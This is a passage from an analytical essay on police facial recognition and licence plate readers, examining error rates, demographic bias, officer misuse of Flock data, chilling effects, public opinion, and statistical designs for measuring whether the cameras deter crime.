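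The error rate per stop is a third measure, and it can differ from the rate per alert. Essex Police list 16 deployments in 2026, with 145 alerts. They record none of the alerts as incorrect, but they do record one "incorrect intervention", which they don't explain. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert.

The same list has only 118 correct interventions, so in about 26 cases the force counted an alert as correct without recording a stop. Some of these may have been repeat alerts for the same person. In others, staff may have had only two pictures to compare. If officers never speak to the person, staff can easily mistake a false alert for a correct one.

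This may partly explain why police report so few errors. With about 2,000 faces on its watchlists, Essex would have had around 50 false alerts in its first 2.59 million scans at the laboratory's rate, but it recorded four. A more innocent explanation is that one unlucky recruit inflated the laboratory's rate. The recruits were also more ethnically mixed than most Essex crowds, and the software made more errors with some ethnic groups than others.

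Essex Police also give a smaller total on their website, 108,000 faces scanned for the same four false alerts, which would make the error rate 24 times as high. The larger total is more believable, because 108,000 would mean an average of about 1,400 faces per deployment, and the Southend deployment alone scanned 39,401.

Small trials provide very little evidence about rare errors. A test at the port of Holyhead in Wales produced no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. A system with a false positive rate of one in 2,500 would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alerts in a test of that size.

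### Two tests of the Essex system

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the Essex system in the field at the same threshold as the laboratory, 55. The system found only 50.7% of the people it should have found, a very different rate from the laboratory's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
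|---|---|---|
| Setting | London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Method | Software run later on recorded footage | Actors walked past police vans during live deployments |
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Detected at threshold 55 | 89% | 51% |

A gap of 38 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance with this many people. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory tested the software on good images, while the Cambridge researchers tested it under the conditions a wanted person would encounter, including the vans, the cameras and the February light.

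The laboratory's recruits walked past the cameras on bright summer days and were told not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken the same day. Even under these conditions, the detection rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. It could be much lower in worse light, with older photographs, or when people look away. The software may also have changed between the tests, since its maker, Corsight, adjusted it in response to the Cambridge results.

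None of these explanations is confirmed. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises the force, suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force's later summary of both studies does not explain the difference.

The Cambridge detection rate of 50.7% is probably the better guide to what happens on a street in Essex. If the false positive rate stays at 0.017%, this lower detection rate reduces precision from 72% to 60% when five people in 10,000 are wanted, and from 34% to 23% when one is. The system would also miss about half of the wanted people who walk past.

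### Differences by race, sex and age

The laboratory's false positive rates differed widely between groups at low thresholds. These rates are for its watchlist of 180,000, so they would be about a hundredth as high for a list of 1,800.

| | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Black men | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Asian women | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
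| Asian men | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The false alarm rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 45, the software wrongly flagged people aged 21 to 29 on 3.2% of their walks, compared with 0.3% for those aged 12 to 20 and 0.2% for those over 41.

A low threshold exposes these differences because it counts weaker resemblances as matches, and the software seems to find more of these among some groups. At a threshold of 50, the differences by sex and ethnicity together were statistically significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, about one Black woman in 375 would trigger a false alert, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. The laboratory therefore judged that combination of threshold and watchlist size not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate would be about one in 3,700, which the laboratory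 considered acceptable.

At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant differences between groups and called the software equitable. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a test with only seven false alerts could hardly have detected a difference. Those alerts involved three people, none of them white. The test does show that a high threshold and a short list make false alerts rare for everybody.

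The Cambridge results suggest the same. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, at least four of six misidentified people would be Black about 4% of the time. Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications.

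The Cambridge researchers also found differences in detection rates. The system correctly identified men more often than women, and its detection rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. In the laboratory's test, detection ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a difference that could be due to chance. A higher detection rate for Black people means that a Black person on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white person, but it does not harm bystanders.

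Reducing the disparity in detection can widen the disparity in false positives. When the laboratory lowered the threshold from 55 to 45, the gap in detection between Black and white men shrank from about eight percentage points to five, but the false positive rate for Black women rose sixfold.

Researchers writing in Policing Insight argue that the systems now used in the UK and US are no less accurate for non-white faces. The Essex tests support this for detection, but whether it holds for false alerts depends on the threshold and the watchlist, so a force that changes either needs to check again. Evidence about one company's software also doesn't apply to another's. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex Police had once justified their threshold with test results for a different system.

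### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group supporting young people affected by violence, walked past facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Thompson said it left him distressed, angry and afraid of being misidentified again, according to a summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), in which the High Court rejected his challenge to the force's policy.

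His fear of another stop was reasonable, because he looked enough like his brother to trigger one alert and could well trigger more for as long as his brother was on the list.

The Metropolitan Police say that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert from live facial recognition. That statement leaves out stops like Thompson's, which did not end in arrest. The force describes the false alert in Croydon as a "brief interaction" in which officers quickly realised the mistake and let the person go. Each stop counts as one false alert, although the two were probably very different for the people involved. Forces could publish how long each mistaken stop lasted and whether officers searched, handcuffed or threatened the person.

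### Do human checks catch the mistakes?

Police reply that software never decides on its own. The Metropolitan Police say trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it.

People can catch most false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm used*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to compare pairs of faces. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom a commercial algorithm had mistaken for each other, and three pairs that showed the same person. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest security setting and 21% of those from the strictest. They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches, so a human check can also let wanted people go.

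Stricter match thresholds make the reviewer's job harder because only the closest lookalikes get through, but they still protect bystanders overall. If a stricter threshold cut false alerts from 100 to one, reviewers would wrongly accept an average of 0.2 matches instead of 8.5.

Trained officers would probably do better than these volunteers, but they also work in harder conditions. The volunteers had sharp, well-lit portraits, unlimited time and no knowledge of the algorithm's result. An officer in a van has a street image, and seeing an alert for a possible match may make the match look more convincing.

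The false alerts in Essex show what human checks miss. The force attributed the one in Southend to a thumbnail image on the watchlist. Three more followed within nine days in August 2025. The first also came from a tiny image file. The second scored 55.19, barely above the threshold, and the force's review found significant similarities between the two faces. The third scored 75.46, and its watchlist image was a side view of a missing child. A threshold of 60 would have prevented the second alert but not the third.

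Essex Police's website attributes all four errors to poor-quality images. That is hard to reconcile with Jennings, who says one image was of reasonable quality and another was well above the recommended file size. Rejecting small images should prevent some mistakes, but it won't help when two people look alike. A human check helps least in those cases, because the reviewer is judging the same resemblance that caused the software's error. This probably happened with Thompson and his brother.

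#### Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches

In a live deployment, an officer can compare the person with the photograph on the spot and clear up many mistakes within minutes. An officer running a retrospective search can't do this, and the search can return the closest faces in the database even if the offender isn't in it. Police may then arrest the wrong person days later, far from the scene.

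Wilding and Booth describe a man whom British police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Showing the match to a witness is not an independent check, because the software selected that face for its resemblance to the offender. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), which studies this problem, cites a count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to police reliance on facial recognition. These cases are evidence against relying on a search result to make an arrest, but they provide little evidence about how often live cameras flag the wrong person.

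#### Armed stops after plate reader errors

Licence plate errors should be much easier to catch, since anyone can compare a few letters and numbers. In 2009, a plate reader in San Francisco mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, and the resulting number belonged to a stolen grey truck. According to a federal appeals court's 2014 ruling in her lawsuit, the photograph was too blurred to read, and the officer who stopped her had not checked the plate himself. Officers pointed guns at Green, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

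In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint after a plate reader alert. The camera had read the number correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same number. The officers drew their guns without checking the state or the type of vehicle, though either check would have taken seconds and been enough to prevent the stop.

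## What does surveillance cost people it never flags?

Even a system that made no mistakes would watch everyone who passed it. People it never flags can lose privacy when it scans them, and more if it keeps a record of where they went. They may also give up lawful activities because someone might be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect.

### What the system keeps

Jaffer reports that police in London's railway trial say the system immediately deletes the image of anyone who doesn't match the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police delete the watchlist after each deployment, according to Computer Weekly. If police follow these rules, nobody can search the system later to find out who walked through Victoria station on a particular afternoon.

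Licence plate readers usually store a record of every vehicle they scan. Flock's cameras make about 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a republished Washington Post investigation. If the United States has about 300 million vehicles, that is roughly two scans per vehicle per day. Flock says its cameras help police investigate a million crimes a year, or about one crime for every 240,000 scans.

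An alert about a stolen car doesn't require storage, because the software can check each license plate against a list within seconds. Police store the scans that don't match so that detectives can search them later, when they know which car they are looking for. Stored scans are useful for solving crimes, but the harm to bystanders depends on how long police keep them.

In August 2026, Flock announced that it was shortening its standard retention period from 30 days to seven (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Missouri's governor then ordered police to delete records within 30 days unless they relate to an active investigation. Wyoming lawmakers considered a limit of three minutes (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). The table shows how many scans each limit would leave in storage if it applied to Flock's whole network.

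| Retention period | Scans in storage at any time |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 billion |
| 7 days | 4.7 billion |
| 3 minutes | 1.4 million |

The real reduction will be smaller than the table suggests, because existing customers may keep their current limits, according to WSB-TV.

Rules for the police may not cover private cameras. Lartey (2025) reports in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* that New Orleans restricted police use of facial recognition in 2022, but officers then received live alerts from 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property.

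Campaigners object to live facial recognition even if police delete the scans. Big Brother Watch calls it a "digital police line-up". If deployments are occasional, a scan that no person looks at and that is deleted at once seems no worse than an officer glancing at a passer-by. Immediate deletion is less reassuring if cameras cover someone's daily route to work, because police could start keeping the scans and passers-by couldn't tell.

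### Officers who tracked their partners

In Georgia, a police chief searched Flock about 600 times for the cars of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter. He texted Bakely about her trips to the shops and the doctor. She took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracking device, and learned the extent of the searches only from a website that publishes police search logs. Prosecutors charged the chief with stalking, but he died before trial.

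The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. In 26 cases, the alleged targets were the officers' current or former romantic partners, those partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which also covers wrongful stops and other misuse, listed 197 incidents by early September.

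Flock says these officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Forty-six of the Post's cases involved Flock, or about one user in 3,000, but this counts only misuse that came to light. Internal investigations first discovered only a few of the cases in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Most emerged after victims complained, which people can do only if they learn about the searches.

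Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wants officers to know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable". This is deterrence applied to the police, and it depends on the risk of getting caught. The system logs every search, but somebody has to read the log and recognise the misuse. If auditors read a random 1% of searches, they would have a 1% chance of seeing an improper search if there were only one, and a 99% chance of seeing at least one if there were 600.

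In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and no one noticed, according to the Institute for Justice.

Officers caught misusing licence plate data also face uneven consequences. Police in San Jose, California, fired an officer who had allegedly looked up a woman for his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence. Prosecutors did not charge him, partly because the state's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate data, Lartey reports.

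### Searches for immigration enforcement

Stored data can also serve purposes that the community collecting it has rejected. Washington State bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. But the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight local agencies had shared their Flock data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point that year.

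The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. The researchers could not tell whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access or the departments had switched on a national sharing option without realising what it did. The Border Patrol gave reasons such as "narcotics trafficking" for some searches, so not all were necessarily about immigration. Flock admitted it had "communicated poorly" and put federal agencies in a separate category that local police could more easily recognise.

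In May 2025, an officer in Texas, which bans almost all abortions, searched Flock cameras across the country and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Washington, which protects access to abortion. A driver's privacy therefore depends on the rules of every agency that can search the data, as well as those of the town that owns the camera.

### Will the new safeguards work?

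Flock says that by January 2027 all its police customers will have to use software that flags unusual searches and locks the officer out until someone reviews them. Officers will have to enter a case code for each search, and agencies will be able to block outside searches for particular purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

These measures should make misuse riskier. Until July 2025, agencies had no option to require officers to enter a case number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The audit software has already flagged a Kentucky officer accused of searching for a former girlfriend's cars 2,048 times between January and May 2026, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Kentucky Officer Accused of Misusing Flock Cameras 2,000 Times* (2026). That is about 14 searches a day. Someone who searched twice a week under a real case code would be much harder to detect.

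Flock says agencies identified more misuse after it introduced the software. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, replies that nobody can tell what share of offenders the software catches without knowing how many offenders there are. A rise in detected misuse could also mean that more officers were misusing the system.

Shorter retention mainly makes it harder to reconstruct people's past movements. It would do less for Bakely, whose former boyfriend sometimes searched dozens of times a week and could have followed her with seven days of data. Even a three-minute limit would not stop an officer from adding a plate to an alert list, as a Florida deputy allegedly did in another company's system to find and pull over an actress he had met.

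Lawyers at the Institute for Justice want officers to get a warrant before searching. This would leave the decision to someone without a personal interest in the target, though police would need an exception for emergencies such as kidnappings. Rankin and Lauer report that Chuck Wexler, who heads a policing think tank, expects department policy to do more than changes by the company.

### Do people change what they do?

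The best-known evidence on chilling effects comes from the internet. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles using a government list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

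To separate a sudden drop from an existing trend, Penney estimated:

views = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × A + b₃ × s

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data, A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after, and s is the number of months since the disclosures. The coefficient b₂ is the immediate change, and b₃ is the change in the monthly trend.

| | All 48 articles | Without the article on Hamas |
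|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in monthly views | −995,000 (over 30%) | −694,000 (about 24%) |
| Trend afterwards | No significant change | Falling by 26,000 a month, after rising by 41,000 |

Penney removed the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had caused two huge spikes in its views. This is a reasonable choice, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out that one article.

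Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% in June 2013, so the terrorism articles' share of all views fell by about 11%. Some of that fall may have been a return to normal, since the Boston Marathon bombing in April had probably increased interest in terrorism. The study is decent evidence that some people avoided lawful reading, but the effect was probably much smaller than 24%.

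Other studies of the disclosures found smaller or shorter-lived effects. Penney cites Marthews and Tucker, who found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%, and Preibusch, who found that people's efforts to protect their privacy online "faded quickly".

These studies measured what people did, which is more informative than asking what they would do, because people can misjudge their own reactions in either direction. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so they leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topics.

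Street cameras could change people's behavior less or more than internet surveillance does. Avoiding a high street may mean giving up a job or a convenient shop, which is much harder than skipping an encyclopedia article, so most people will probably keep running their errands. But a visible camera with police beside it is harder to forget than a distant intelligence agency, so it could have more effect on optional and sensitive activities, such as attending a protest or visiting a clinic.

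#### Experiments on being watched

Experiments confirm that being watched can change behaviour straight away. *Big brother*, a 2024 paper on surveillance and perception, cites studies in which people who thought they were being watched gave more to others and were less likely to steal, cheat or litter. They were also less likely to look at provocative images, although doing so is lawful.

Even pictures of eyes may change how people behave. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* cites field studies in which such pictures led people to pay for drinks more often at an honesty box and reduced bicycle thefts on a university campus. But some researchers doubt that the effect is robust, and it may be weaker where people already expect others to watch them, according to *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*. One more camera on a busy shopping street might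 therefore have little effect on behaviour.

These experiments mostly measure small acts over a short time, so they can't show whether someone would stop going to a mosque after a year of surveillance. But they suggest that deterrence and chilling effects have a common cause, which is worry about being seen. A camera can cause that worry in a teenager hanging around with friends as well as in a thief.

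#### Protest and worship

British police planned to use live facial recognition at protests on 16 May 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) predicted that this would "put many people off expressing their views", which is plausible but not a measured effect. Research in China has linked police facial recognition to fewer protests, but protesters there face much greater risks if police identify them, so the effect in Britain could be far smaller.

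ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said some worshippers prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. His account describes actual behaviour near a street camera, but it is second-hand and does not show how many people stayed away. The same article says constant government surveillance makes many people feel they must watch what they say and do, so the camera may have been only part of the reason.

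Police could measure some of these effects using counts they already have. Live facial recognition records how many faces it scans, and ordinary people-counters could provide figures for days without it. A drop in visitors on deployment days would suggest that people were avoiding the area, though the counts could not show whether those people were wanted by police or just nervous. Protest organisers could also survey members who stayed at home.

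### Who lives with the cameras?

Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, estimated how many cameras are visible from the street in 16 large cities. They took 100,000 Google Street View images from each city, used software to find possible cameras, and had people check the results. They then adjusted for cameras the software had missed and streets the images did not cover:

estimated cameras = confirmed cameras / (share of streets covered × share of cameras detected)

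Images covering about half of Boston's street network showed 516 confirmed cameras. The software detected about 63% of visible cameras, so the estimate for the whole city is 516 / (0.50 × 0.63), or roughly 1,600. Density ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul, with London at 0.45.

In the ten American cities, cameras were more common in neighbourhoods with a larger share of ethnic minority residents. The researchers found a camera in 0.38% of images from areas with a 50% minority population, compared with 0.20% where the share was 10%. Part of this gap arises because business districts have more cameras. Adjusting for city and type of land use reduces the gap from 0.18 percentage points to about 0.13.

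The study did not adjust for crime, so the remaining gap could arise because people install cameras where there is more crime. The researchers say they do not know the cause. They also often could not tell who owned a camera or whether it worked, and they missed indoor and hidden cameras. The results therefore show unequal exposure to cameras in general, not to police surveillance or AI.

There is less evidence on facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police plan to move their new cameras as crime hotspots change, starting in the West End, where many of the people scanned will be visitors. A list of camera sites can't show which groups police scan most, because the people on a street may differ from its residents.

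Police can reasonably reply that cameras should go where people suffer most from crime. Suppose one neighbourhood has 100 robberies a year and another of the same size has 20. If cameras prevent 13% of robberies in either place, they prevent 13 in the first and fewer than three in the second. Spreading cameras evenly would give less protection to people in the first neighbourhood, who may well be poorer and less able to move away or pay for private security.

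This argument works only if the system prevents crime. In Kansas City, gunshot detectors brought extra police attention to a poorer, mostly non-white area without measurably reducing shootings.

Choosing camera sites by recorded crime can also create a feedback loop. Police find more drug offences where they look for them, which can justify more cameras in the same place. Reports from victims are a better guide because they depend less on where officers patrol. Even then, the cameras may benefit some neighbours and burden others. For example, a shopkeeper may have fewer thefts while a young man who walks past every day gets most of the scrutiny.

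### Reassurance and public support

Many bystanders want this surveillance. A camera that helps someone feel safe enough to walk home at night benefits them even if it doesn't reduce crime. Most staff in Bunnings' New Zealand stores said facial recognition had improved safety, but no controlled study appears to have tested whether live facial recognition makes the public less afraid of crime. A facial recognition van surrounded by police could reassure some people and convince others that the area is dangerous. Surveys before and after a deployment, in places with and without cameras, could show which reaction is more common.

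The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that around 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition. A 2026 Opinium survey suggests that public opinion is more complicated. Face Int, which commissioned the survey, sells facial verification and so has an interest in how people view the technology. The figures come from Jaffer and Computer Weekly.

| View in the Face Int survey | Share of Londoners |
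|---|---|
| Support some police use | 70% |
| Want the public to have a say in how it is used | 72% |
| Worry that errors could lead to arrests of innocent people | About two-thirds |
| See it as a step towards a surveillance society | 66% |
| Worry about how images of faces are stored | 62% |
| Want it used only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards | More than half |

These answers are compatible. If 70% support some police use and 66% see a step towards a surveillance society, at least 36% must hold both views, so police citing the first figure and campaigners citing the second would be counting many of the same people.

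The word "some" also means that supporters include both people who would accept facial recognition only to find murderers and people who want it on every street. If everyone who insisted on a clear benefit and strong safeguards was among the 70%, fewer than 20% of Londoners supported police use without those conditions. Asking about "finding dangerous criminals" would probably produce more support than asking about "scanning everyone who walks past", although both describe the same deployment.

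The London sample may be small too. Computer Weekly describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults. If Londoners were included in proportion to their share of the UK population, there were about 270 of them, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The difference between 70% and Rowley's 80% is larger than that, but the questions may have differed.

Neither figure measures what people near the cameras think. Someone in a suburb without cameras can support them without losing any privacy, or oppose them without facing the crime the cameras are meant to prevent. Before making cameras permanent, a police force could ask residents, workers and regular visitors about the actual watchlist, hours and retention rules, and publish the answers by age and ethnicity.

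## How can deterrence be measured?

Western Australia's facial recognition trial ended on 31 October 2026 with 122 arrests from 1,380,882 scanned faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Three operations at the Perth Royal Show scanned 223,749 of those faces but led to only three arrests. The low count could mean that wanted people heard about the cameras and stayed away, which would be deterrence. It could also mean that they seldom go to agricultural shows or that the software missed them.

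A large number of arrests is just as ambiguous, because it includes only people the cameras did not deter. If a police force treats few arrests as a sign of deterrence and many arrests as a sign of effectiveness, it would interpret any number of arrests as support for the cameras, so the number is not evidence that they work.

### Predictions that could fail

Police can make the claim testable by stating in advance which results would count against it. For example, if publicity keeps wanted people away, alerts per face should fall as word spreads. The Western Australian cameras raised about one alert per 4,300 faces up to September. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives a final total of 292 alerts. Later deployments raised about one alert per 3,800 faces, excluding the Royal Show, which probably came after the September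 count. These rates show no sign of a fall, though police may have changed the sites or lengthened the watchlist.

A better test would compare the number of alerts with a forecast. *Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024) describes a model that simulates how a crowd moves around a police van, its cameras and the sign announcing them, to estimate the chance that a wanted person in the area passes the cameras. Suppose police think that 12 people on the watchlist would normally visit during a deployment. If half would pass the cameras and the software detects half of those, police should expect three alerts. They would get none by chance only about 5% of the time, so getting none would suggest that people stayed away. The figure of 12 is the weak point, because police would have to estimate it from where people on the list live and where officers have met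 them before.

Police should also choose one main outcome before they see the results. If cameras have no effect and researchers test ten independent types of crime, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change. The Metropolitan Police highlighted the type of crime that fell most in Croydon, which could have fallen most by chance. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering the evaluation as early as possible in a project's design. This matters partly because there are no control areas left once every high street has cameras.

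### How many crimes does a test need?

A well-designed test can still fail if there are too few crimes to count. Suppose researchers count 1,000 crimes in each of four cells: an area with cameras and a control area, before and after installation. If crimes happen independently and at random, the standard error of the log ratio, which compares the changes in the two areas, is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = √(4/1,000) ≈ 0.063

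A result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.124 here. Converting back from logarithms gives e^(−0.124) ≈ 0.88, so only a fall of about 12% or more would be significant. With 50 shootings in each cell, the standard error is 0.28 and the fall would have to be at least about 43%.

Even these figures understate how large an effect must be for a study to detect it reliably. If cameras cut crime by 12%, about half of all such studies would, by chance, estimate a smaller cut and report no significant effect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a study needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

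Real crime counts also fluctuate more than this model assumes. One burglar may break into ten houses in a week, and warm weather can fill a whole town centre with drinkers. Farrington, Gill and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of closed-circuit television on crime*, estimated the extra variation from monthly crime counts in English camera schemes. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, give the resulting formula:

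variance / mean = 0.0008 × N + 1.2

Here N is the number of crimes in an area in a year. The ratio is always 1 in the simple model, but the correction raises it to 2 for an area with 1,000 crimes, which doubles the variance. The table applies this correction to one area with cameras and one control area, each observed for a year before and a year after installation.

| Crimes per cell | Smallest significant fall, simple model | Smallest significant fall, corrected | True fall needed for an 80% chance of significance, corrected |
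|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 46% | 59% |
| 200 | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 12% | 17% |

A study of two areas with 1,000 crimes a year would probably fail to detect the 13% fall that ordinary cameras achieve on average. Using bigger areas helps less and less, because crime counts also fluctuate more in busy areas. If the formula holds for very large counts, no comparison of two single areas over these periods could show a significant fall of less than about 10%. Ten pairs of areas with 1,000 crimes per cell could show a significant fall of about 5% if the areas fluctuate independently.

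Dividing the same crimes into days or hours does not make an estimate of deterrence more precise. Wheeler (2024), in *poisson designs and minimum detectable effects*, simulated 20 periods in which one area had 139 crimes in total and another had 187. Analysing all 40 counts gave the same estimate and standard error as analysing the two totals. A small control group also limits what researchers can detect. If it has only 100 crimes, a fall of less than about 18% will never be statistically significant, however long they watch the other area.

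This makes rare crimes and small towns especially hard to study. *The problem is not just sample size* gives the example of a randomised experiment with police at crime hot spots in smaller cities, where crime was so low that the experiment could have detected only very large effects.

### Which places or times to compare

Deploying a system more times cannot make up for the lack of a comparison. South Wales Police carried out 69 trials of live facial recognition between 2017 and 2020, but Computer Weekly reports that the Cardiff University evaluators were "unable to quantify what, if any, impact the technology had on crime prevention".

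#### Random sites

The College of Policing calls a randomised controlled trial the most robust way to evaluate an AI tool. If a coin toss decides which places get cameras, places that have just had an unusually bad year are equally likely to end up in either group. Braga and Weisburd show that this can matter in practice. They analysed 60 tests of police work at crime hot spots. On average, crime fell by about 11% in the randomised tests and about 17% in the others. (They give 12% and 21%, because they read the ratio itself as a percentage.)

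*Evaluation of Camera Use to Prevent Crime in Commuter Parking Facilities* (La Vigne and Lowry, 2011) describes a trial at stations in and around Washington, DC. The researchers sorted 50 car parks into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to get cameras and warning signs at the exits. In the following year, car crime rose by 14% in both groups.

The researchers had planned for a 55% fall in crime because the falls reported for earlier schemes ranged from 50% to 100%. Their monthly averages imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 28%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these cameras did not achieve the 37% fall that the meta-analysis found for car parks, but they could still have prevented 13% of crimes.

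The trial also shows what can go wrong after randomisation. The transit police disbanded their car theft unit shortly before the cameras arrived, and the researchers could not establish whether anyone used the photographs. At six stations, some car parks had cameras and others did not, so a thief put off by the signs in one car park might also have avoided those without cameras. At some stations, police records did not show which car park a crime had happened in.

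#### Random on and off periods

A city with only one suitable site can randomise time instead, by drawing lots for the weeks in which the system runs. The site then serves as its own control, and researchers need only two crime counts, one for the "on" weeks and one for the "off" weeks. If each count is 1,000, the simple model can detect a fall of about 8% instead of 12%.

The Fortaleza roadblocks came close to this design. Carvalho and Guerra explain that police wanted to surprise drivers and chose times and places for road safety, not in response to waves of violent crime. But police did not choose them at random, so the choices may still have followed some hidden pattern. Croydon's cameras ran only while officers were deployed, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, so the Metropolitan Police could have chosen the days at random.

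This design works badly if the effects outlast the "on" period. If thieves stay away for three days after the cameras go off, crime is also lower in the "off" period and the cameras look less effective than they are. Longer periods reduce the problem, especially if researchers leave out the first few days after each switch. An arrest that removes a burglar for three months is harder to deal with, because it lowers crime in both kinds of period.

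#### Staggered rollouts

A city that plans to put cameras everywhere can install them in random order and use the places still waiting as control areas. The researchers in Stockholm and Medellín had to argue that the order of installation was unrelated to crime. Choosing the order by lottery would have made that argument unnecessary, at almost no cost.

Without random assignment, trends in the groups being compared may already be diverging before installation, as West points out about the study of Flock's plate readers. Researchers should also count crime across the whole city. Alexandrie reports that in an earlier version of the Montevideo study, a rise in crime in unmonitored parts of the city fully offset the fall near the cameras.

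#### Synthetic controls

A synthetic control, the weighted comparison that Piza and colleagues built for Kansas City's gunshot detectors, suits a system that is already in place. It requires long records and many places without the system. Researchers can test the method by treating places that never had the system as if they did. If a tenth of these false installations appear to prevent as much crime as the real one, the result could easily be due to chance.

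The method cannot remove the effect of other changes limited to the covered area, such as a new patrol. Results can also depend heavily on the details, as the two conflicting analyses of shootings in Chicago show.

#### Switched-off and dummy systems

None of these designs shows whether a system deters people because they can see it or because it functions. Researchers can separate the two effects by independently varying whether the system is visible and whether it functions.

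| | Switched off | Working |
|---|---|---|
| **Out of sight** | No effect | Arrests, and whatever offenders learn from them |
| **Visible** | Deterrence by appearance | Both |

In the Washington trial, a typical car park had one working camera and two dummies, which cost about $50 each. Nobody seems to have used the working cameras' photographs, so the trial mainly tested whether the sight of a camera deters people. The researchers could also have tested whether working cameras deter more than dummies by giving some car parks only dummies and others only working cameras.

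Offenders may eventually learn that a dummy does nothing, so a trial of a few weeks could overstate its effect. Hidden facial recognition would also conflict with police promises to operate it openly. A more acceptable test of facial recognition would compare visible cameras that are on with visible cameras that are off. Signs could truthfully state that the cameras operate at randomly chosen times.

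### Deterrence, arrests or patrols?

Once researchers know that a deployment reduced crime, they still have to find out how. Most research has focused on deterrence, as Piza notes, but deterrence, arrests and patrols would each produce different patterns.

| | Visible equipment deters | Arrests remove offenders | Officers deter |
|---|---|---|---|
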